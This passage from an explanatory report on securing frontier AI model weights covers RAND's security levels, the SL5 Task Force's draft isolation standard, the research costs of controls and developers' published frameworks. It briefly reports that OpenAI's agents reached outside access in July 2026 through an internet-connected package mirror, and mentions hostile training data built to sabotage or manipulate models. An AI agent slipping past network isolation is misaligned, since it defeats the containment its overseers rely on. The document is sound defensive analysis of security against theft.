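The 70% and 90% are the midpoints of RAND's bands for scores of 4 and 5. The true chances against a hardened layer should be lower, since RAND's scores are for attacks on an SL1 victim. Every failed attempt also risks alerting the defender. But layers are rarely fully independent. If the sandbox and the cluster's firewall both run on Linux, one flaw in the Linux kernel may let an attacker through both. Eight layers built on the same software could give only as much protection as two or three independent ones.

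At SL5, the developer keeps all weights except copies in production use on a completely isolated network. Nobody works there unsupervised, and guards routinely inspect devices. The developer makes its own software and hardware or buys them from an extremely reliable source, and it searches for zero-days in the systems it depends on. Mathematical proofs confirm that key hardware components behave as designed. Security takes priority over keeping the service running, so engineers are not allowed to plug in an outside device even to fix an urgent fault.

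RAND judged in 2024 that no developer could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state using off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice. It said SL5 was not yet possible, some of the necessary measures might take about five years to develop and deploy, and developers would probably need help from national security agencies. A model that serves customers is the hardest to protect because customers have to be able to reach it. RAND recommended developing sealed devices that run a model and return its replies but never release the weights. A research cluster has no customers, so a developer can isolate it without waiting for such devices.

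### The SL5 Task Force's draft standard

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group of AI developers, data-centre operators and government specialists, is trying to work out what that isolation would involve. In its preliminary draft, published in March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues want developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. The draft mainly covers measures that need years of preparation, such as those involving buildings and chips. People from Anthropic, OpenAI and several other companies contributed, though being listed in the acknowledgements does not imply that they endorse the draft.

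The task force designed the standard around a developer close to automating its own AI research. Such a developer would gain more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it, which makes an isolated network easier to justify.

The draft has two nested zones. The outer zone, called the SL5 Network, has no connection to outside networks. It can include several data centres and offices connected by encrypted links. Each link passes through at least two encryption devices from different suppliers, so a flaw in one product does not expose the traffic.

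Weight enclaves inside it hold the protected models and every system that needs direct access to them. Each enclave stays within a single building and has no direct network connection to other enclaves. Hardware limits how much data can leave an enclave, and larger transfers have to go on encrypted disks.

If the researcher's fine-tuning job used one of these protected models, it would have to run in an enclave that runs only tested and cryptographically signed code. She could not write or change code there interactively, and her packages would need the same testing and signatures as her own program. Her metrics would go through the capped link to a tracker in the outer zone. Experiments that do not need the weights, including those that AI models write and run, would happen in confined environments in the outer zone under looser rules.

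This arrangement would have blocked the route OpenAI's agents took in July 2026, through a package mirror with internet access. The draft does not permit such a connection, and outside data and code must first enter a separate staging area for screening. A flaw in an internal mirror might still give an attacker control of the outer zone, but the attacker would then have to get into an enclave and find a way out of the whole network.

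Requiring signatures gives limited protection against zero-days, because a program that someone approved and signed may still have a flaw. An attacker who sends it malicious input can sometimes take it over without loading any new program. Thiergart and colleagues discuss a related problem, in which an attacker combines individually approved operations to leak data. They want chips that verify whole sequences of operations, or fixed combinations of operations that engineers have checked together.

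They also want confidential computing that the AI chips control themselves. NVIDIA's recent Blackwell chips fall short because their memory protection depends on the machine's main processor and their security claims exclude physical attacks. Chip makers need years to add such features, so developers have to ask for them early in the design.

The draft grades staff from SenL-1, for ordinary employees, to SenL-5, for those who look after the weights. Each level brings deeper screening and closer monitoring, with rescreening every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5. Only SenL-5 staff may enter the secure areas without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Phones and other wireless devices are not allowed inside, and shielded racks limit what an eavesdropper could learn from the machines' electromagnetic emissions.

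### What the draft leaves open

Thiergart and colleagues list three questions that could change the design:

- **Vetting.** Private companies cannot use government records and investigators as a security clearance does, so their checks may not catch an agent whom a state has prepared for years. RAND's score of 5 for placed candidates at OC5 makes this a serious gap.
- **Hostile data.** Training data and other outside material may contain content designed to sabotage a model or manipulate it. The draft requires screening but concedes that the best current methods are insufficient against sophisticated attackers.
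- **Long-distance links.** Nobody has established that encryption devices can protect links between sites against a top state. If they cannot, developers would have to move large volumes of data on disks, which might rule out training one model across several sites.

The third question also affects how much the air gap protects. Links between cities normally run over cables that outsiders can reach, so the outer zone's isolation depends on the encryption devices, which may have zero-days. A network within one guarded building does not have this weakness.

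The draft does not set a number for the bandwidth cap either, and that number matters most against states because they can wait. At RAND's suggested limit of 1% of the weights' size per year, a thief who could compress the weights 16-fold would need more than six years to copy them out. Compressing them 100-fold, which nobody has shown to work on a frontier model, would cut that to about one year, well within the time that RAND allows an OC5 operation. Under the draft, the thief would also have to get the data across the outer air gap.

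The chips may not arrive in time. A developer's own security chief would certify its buildings, which may give less assurance than a government inspection. Laws in California and Illinois may restrict how closely employers can monitor staff. Even Anthropic, which contributed to the draft, has doubts about building isolated networks within one to two years, which suggests that the timetable is tight.

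In *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the SL5 Task Force puts the best practice of leading developers below SL5 and expects AI to automate research before those developers reach it. In May 2025, Thiergart guessed informally that most leading developers had nearly finished SL2 and were moving into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. No public audit supports or contradicts her estimate.

### Would any of it be enough?

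RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed widely about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 benchmark would already protect against every attacker, while others thought no system could ever be a significant obstacle to an OC5 operation. They disagreed most about the measures that would do the most harm to productivity, collaboration and company culture.

RAND does not set out the arguments for either extreme. The best case for SL3 is probably that states usually take the easiest route, and SL3 closes most of the easy ones, such as stray copies, stolen passwords and unlimited staff access. But SL3 requires only two independent layers and does not require an isolated network. A patient state with a supply of zero-days and a recruited employee has a good chance of getting through both layers.

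Google's figures are some evidence that defences make a difference against attackers with zero-days, although RAND lists intelligence agencies among the well-defended organisations that suffered severe breaches. Browser makers have spent years hardening their products, and browsers accounted for less than 10% of the zero-days exploited in 2025. Google cautions that attackers have also become better at hiding, which would lower the count too. Still, several attacks on phones needed three or more flaws, and attackers would have little reason to use extra flaws if defences made no difference.

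Forcing a state to spend more is useful even if some operations would still succeed. An air gap lowers an OC4 operation's chance of getting in to 20–40%, but an OC5 operation still has a 60–80% chance. A developer that achieves real isolation would therefore mainly have to worry about the few operations that a state values most, and one of those could well target the weights of the world's most capable model.

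## What the controls cost research, and where more of them adds little

An air gap hinders the developer's own researchers as well as foreign intelligence services, and less restrictive controls do the same to a lesser degree. A developer that kept adding controls could slow its research a lot without making theft much less likely. How much another control helps depends on which attackers it affects and which easier routes they still have.

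### Where the costs fall

Stronger sandboxes such as gVisor use more computing power because they take longer than the host's kernel to handle a job's system calls. If a job spends a share f of its time on system calls without the sandbox, and the sandbox makes those calls k times slower, the job takes 1 + f × (k − 1) times as long.

If system calls take 5 times as long (k = 5), a training job that spends 1% of its time on them takes 4% longer, which on a cluster of 16,000 GPUs is like losing 640 of them. A job that prepares training data by opening millions of small files, and spends 30% of its time on system calls, takes 2.2 times as long. These values are illustrative. OpenAI, which was using gVisor in 2024, did not say how much it slowed jobs down.

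Approvals make researchers wait. Anthropic has described the steps of its approval system for model weights, but not how many requests it handles or how long they take. A few long waits may cost more than many short ones. If a 1,000-GPU job is ready on Friday evening and nobody approves it until Monday morning, the reserved GPUs sit idle for about 60 hours, which wastes about $120,000 at an assumed $2 per GPU-hour. Researchers can avoid most of this waste by asking for approval when they schedule a job instead of when it is due to start.

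Some tools stop working altogether. Under the draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues, researchers could not code interactively in the enclaves that hold the weights. They often work this way, changing a few lines, running them and looking at the result. Assuming that testing and signing new code took an hour, a researcher could try at most eight changes in an eight-hour day.

The draft's screening of incoming data would also take staff time, because people have to review what the automated checks flag. If a developer brings in a million documents a day and the checks flag 0.1% of them, staff have 1,000 to review. At two minutes each, that is 33 hours of reading a day, or more than four full-time reviewers. The draft lets developers review only a sample, provided it is large enough to show whether the screening works.

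Anthropic reported that 5.2% of its employees worked in security or security-adjacent roles in May 2025, near the bottom of the 5–10% it had anticipated in its ASL-3 standard. That figure covers all of the company's security work, including laptops and customer data, so only some of those employees work on controls for research clusters. It also excludes the time researchers lose when they have to request access or rebuild their software, or when jobs are paused, as OpenAI's Astra jobs were in August 2026.

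Anthropic said that its extra reviews of changes to sensitive code did not significantly slow engineering. The company was judging its own controls and gave no measurement, but the claim is plausible because the reviews covered only some of its code and it used its own model to help with routine reviews.

Researchers who work around the rules can create openings for thieves that didn't exist before. Someone who can't get a file out before a deadline may copy it to a machine with looser rules, ask for a permanent exception, or leave a session open for days to avoid requesting access again. Anthropic was working to reduce such exceptions in 2025 but did not say how many there were. A developer can count its own from its records. If half of all jobs run under an exception, the rule gives about half the protection but imposes nearly the full burden.

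### Six steps and what each leaves open

The table lists the main controls roughly in order of how much they disrupt research. Each row assumes the developer has already adopted the controls above it.

| Step | Attackers it newly hinders | Main cost | Route that stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package mirror and default-deny | Authors of mass-market malware; careless staff who send files to the wrong place | Requests for new packages and sites | Permitted sites that accept uploads |
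| Stronger sandboxes | Malicious code in jobs that don't hold the weights | Slower jobs, incompatible tools | Code inside a job that does hold them |
| Bandwidth limits | Anyone sending large weights over the network, including opportunistic insiders | Exceptions for large transfers | Small models, passwords, ideas, portable drives |
| Two-party control and restricted weight interfaces | Determined insiders with privileged access; thieves with one stolen account | Waiting, rewritten research tools | Two people working together, or a careless approver |
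| Hardware-enforced limits | State operators and administrators who can take over the software that enforces a cap | New equipment, limits that staff can't quickly raise | Physical removal, tampered hardware |
| Full air gap | State operators attacking over the internet | Separate facilities, slow imports, no outside services | Recruited staff, tampered supplies, disks |

The second column is a judgement based on how the controls work, because nobody has tested these steps one by one against real attackers. Expert opinion is a weak substitute, because RAND found that experts agreed more about which measures belong at each security level than about which provide most of the protection.

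The first step is the best value. A developer can buy most of what it needs, and RAND advises organisations with modest security budgets to rely on existing products, because building their own is more likely to introduce new flaws than fix old ones. The ongoing work is reviewing requests. If each of 200 researchers asks for one new package or site a month, staff have about ten requests to check per working day. A developer that can't answer these quickly will probably end up with a very long allowlist or many workarounds.

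RAND's experts disagreed about how much bandwidth limits would hinder legitimate work, with some expecting little restriction and others severe harm. The first group is probably right for a research cluster that sends out mostly graphs and text.

Hardware limits disrupt research more than software limits because staff cannot easily change them. If a software cap is too low, an engineer can raise it in minutes. A hardware cap can't be raised that easily, so a developer needs a good understanding of its normal traffic before installing one. RAND warns that SL4, the level at which it introduces these limits, may require changes to how data centres are set up. It also says that SL4 requires "significantly more compromises on productivity, convenience, and efficiency" than the levels below.

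A full air gap cuts researchers off from every outside service they use, including code-hosting sites, public model libraries and commercial trackers. The developer has to run and update its own copies. Results from Anthropic's prototype isolated environments would be better evidence of this burden than the opinions RAND collected.

The SL5 Task Force's version of isolation could also restrict how developers train models. Sites training one model together normally exchange updates every few seconds or minutes, and each update can be as large as the model. The draft requires large transfers to move by disk, which could make multi-site training infeasible. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that sites training a model by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) could get around this by exchanging updates by disk once a day. A 90-day run would then need about 90 exchanges. Developers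 that can fit all their training into one building would lose little, but others would have to change their methods or build larger sites.

RAND generally recommends putting mature versions of one level's controls in place before paying for the next, because costs rise steeply with each level. But it recommends that developers who need to move up several levels within a few years start on anything that takes years to build while they are still finishing the lower levels.

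### The turning point depends on the attacker

A thief needs only one route to work, so strengthening a route the thief wasn't going to use achieves little. RAND makes the same point about whole categories of attack, saying that extra spending on defences against hacking does not make up for weak physical security or staff who can be bribed.

Suppose a cluster administrator wants to steal the weights. Say, with invented numbers, that escaping a sandbox, as an ordinary user would have to, has a 10% chance of working, and using administrator rights has a 50% chance. If the two attempts are independent, an administrator who tries both has a 55% chance of succeeding at least once.

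A stronger sandbox that halves the first chance to 5% lowers the total by only 2.5 percentage points, to 52.5%. Requiring a second person to approve administrator actions lowers the total to 19% if it cuts the second chance to 10%. Adding the stronger sandbox then lowers the total by another 4.5 points, to 14.5%, so the sandbox helps more once the second approver is in place.

The point at which more controls add little is different for the other attackers. Against mass-market malicious packages, the first step provides most of the benefit. A stronger sandbox still helps in jobs that run untrusted code without holding weights. In jobs that do hold weights, the developer gains more by removing upload sites from the allowlist, which puts little burden on research. A second approver hardly helps, because the request comes from an honest colleague.

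More controls can eventually increase the risk from careless staff, because every new rule adds settings that someone can get wrong and gives people another reason to look for a shortcut. Once default-deny is in place, the money is probably better spent on regularly testing the isolation and deleting stray copies of the weights.

Keeping large weights off laptops and capping outgoing traffic is usually enough to stop an opportunistic insider from taking the weights. Hardware limits on the cluster would add almost nothing. Documents and code on the insider's laptop would remain exposed, and a developer worried about those should spend its next dollar on securing laptops.

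State operators are the exception, because none of the six steps is clearly pointless against them. Each step closes a route, and a state may have the means to use any route left open. A control is wasted when it repeats a protection already in place, as a second sandbox does if it depends on the same kernel. A hardware cap or a guard who searches bags, by contrast, forces the attacker to use a different method.

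### A 200-person research group chooses

A hypothetical research group of 200 people already has an internal package mirror, default-deny egress and ordinary containers, and can make one improvement this year. It could run every job in a stricter sandbox, or it could require a second person to approve access to the weights and changes to the cluster's controls. All the numbers in this example are assumptions.

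The group spends $100 million a year on computing, and the stricter sandbox slows its jobs by 3% on average, which costs $3 million a year. Each person also loses three working days repairing tools that break. At $250 an hour for staff time, that adds $1.2 million in the first year.

Forty people need to open the weights or change the controls, and each makes two requests a week for 48 weeks. Each request takes five minutes of the approver's time and half an hour of the requester's. The 3,840 requests a year take 2,240 hours of staff time, which costs $560,000. Ten approvers could manage the 16 requests per working day, but a single manager would be tempted to stop reading them.

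The next table gives an assumed chance, for each kind of attacker, that the group loses its best model's weights within a year.

| Attacker | Now | With the stricter sandbox | With the second approver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious dependency | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| Careless staff | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Opportunistic insider | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Determined insider with privileged access | 1.0% | 0.9% | 0.3% |
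| State operator | 2.0% | 1.7% | 1.8% |
| Total, roughly | 4.3% | 3.6% | 3.0% |

The row for careless staff covers weights that an outsider steals after an employee exposes them. The totals are simple sums of the rows, which is accurate enough for chances this small.

The sandbox removes 0.7 percentage points of risk for $3 million a year, or about $4.3 million per point, excluding first-year repairs. The second approver removes 1.3 points for $560,000, or about $430,000 per point. On these assumptions, the group should choose the second approver. State operators would then account for 60% of the remaining risk, and neither option affects them much.

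Three changes to the assumptions would weaken or reverse the result:

- **Slow approvals.** If each request left the requester idle for about three hours, the approvals would cost as much per year as the sandbox. They would still remove nearly twice as much risk. The two options would cost the same per point only if the wait reached almost six hours.
- **More untrusted code.** Suppose the group's AI agents write and run their own programs all day, and the chance of theft by malicious code is 3% now, 1% with the sandbox and 2.9% with the approver. The sandbox then removes 2.4 points and the approver still removes 1.3. The sandbox remains more expensive per point, but a group that wanted the larger reduction would choose it.
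- **A narrower approval rule.** If the rule covers only the weights, an administrator can still change the cluster's controls alone. If the chance of theft by a privileged insider then falls only to 0.8%, the approver removes 0.8 points in total, barely more than the sandbox.

The method is more useful than the answer. A real group could measure its own waiting times and slowdown within a few weeks by trying each option on a small team. It could not measure the chances of theft, but it could check whether doubling or halving each one would change its choice.

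### Should one developer pay for the highest levels alone?

RAND's experts disagreed most about the costliest measures at SL4 and SL5, and developers' published policies reflect the same doubt.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026), the AI laboratory's policy on severe risks, weighs security against "costs to innovation". It recommends a minimum security level for models that reach each of five dangerous capabilities. The levels follow RAND's, with an extra one called SL2+, which adds measures against insiders and well-resourced criminals to RAND's SL2, such as a dedicated insider-risk team and sandboxes for untrusted inputs.

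| What the model can do | Recommended level | Reason for not going higher, or for accepting the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with few or moderate resources cause severe harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | SL2+ | The people it would help most are unlikely to be able to steal it |
| Greatly assist high-impact cyberattacks | SL2+ | Automated defence and social adaptation could limit the damage |
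| Systematically manipulate people in high-stakes settings | SL2+ | Harm would come more slowly, and society could defend itself |
| Substantially speed up AI progress | SL3 | The speed-up would come from whole systems and workflows, not the weights alone |
| Fully automate any of Google's AI research teams at similar cost | SL4 | A thief could quickly develop far more powerful systems |

The first reason assumes that the people who would misuse the weights have to steal them personally, but a more capable thief could publish or sell them. The framework does acknowledge that a leak of such a model could be highly damaging.

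Google DeepMind accepts substantial costs to innovation only in the last row, where it says the whole field must adopt SL4. It expects all its recommended levels to have "limited social utility" unless every frontier developer applies them, though it says its own security may often exceed those levels.

An example shows why a developer might say this. Suppose five developers have equally dangerous models, and each has an independent 20% chance of losing its weights. The chance that at least one model leaks is 67%. If one developer cuts its risk to 2%, the chance falls only to 60%. If all five do, it falls to about 10%. The first developer to invest pays the full cost of its security, but the public benefits little until the others follow.

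The argument is much weaker when one developer is clearly ahead, because that developer's security then almost entirely determines whether a thief can get a model that capable. The argument also gives every developer a reason to wait for the others. Google DeepMind's framework allows the company to judge its security adequate if it matches or exceeds what others apply to similar models, even if it falls short of the recommended level. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the policies of 12 companies, found that several measured risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could allow standards to weaken collectively over time. The review covered written commitments, so it doesn't show how well any company protects its weights.

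Anthropic has taken a similar position since February 2026. Its current Responsible Scaling Policy recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly equal to RAND's SL4 for models that could replace scarce experts in developing new biological or chemical weapons, and for models that could automate AI research. The company says it cannot commit to following these recommendations unilaterally. It promises to keep its existing protections and to fund "moonshot" research projects to develop stronger ones. In April 2026, it reported that it had launched the projects it had planned.

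Under the policy, if Anthropic has built or is about to build a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, the company will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This commitment lasts only as long as the company believes it has a significant lead.

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI policy research centre, notes that Anthropic did not lower any existing protection when it made the change. The company also promised to match a competitor's measures if they are more effective and it can adopt them at similar cost. This could raise standards, since Anthropic would have to follow a developer that found a cheap way to achieve strong isolation. The promise does nothing for measures that remain expensive for everyone, which probably include full air gaps.

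The SL5 Task Force tries to make the burden easier to accept by postponing much of it. Developers would pay early for buildings and chips, but researchers would not work under the strictest rules until a model justified them. The approach depends on developers recognising that point early enough. If a model became worth a state's top-priority effort during the six-month switch to SL5, it would still be protected only by the old controls.

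A commenter on an online forum, who used to work in formal security, predicted that no company would ever adopt RAND's SL5 measures, arguing that either the isolation requirement or the supplier restrictions would be enough to rule them out. The commenter thought such measures were necessary but not sufficient to protect weights in use from a top state for two years. In the commenter's experience, organisations that refuse a necessary measure usually adopt a much weaker one and treat it as equivalent.

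The prediction is probably too strong, since OpenAI and Anthropic have taken steps towards isolating some systems. Isolating most of a research organisation would be much harder.

The warning about weaker substitutes is harder to dismiss. Google DeepMind says its levels follow RAND's goals and principles, not the specific measures in RAND's benchmarks. This is a legitimate reading, because RAND did not intend the benchmarks as a complete standard. But it means a company can describe its security as aligned with SL4 without hardware-enforced limits or any other particular SL4 measure. Outsiders could judge such a claim only if the company published which RAND measures it had left out and what it used instead.
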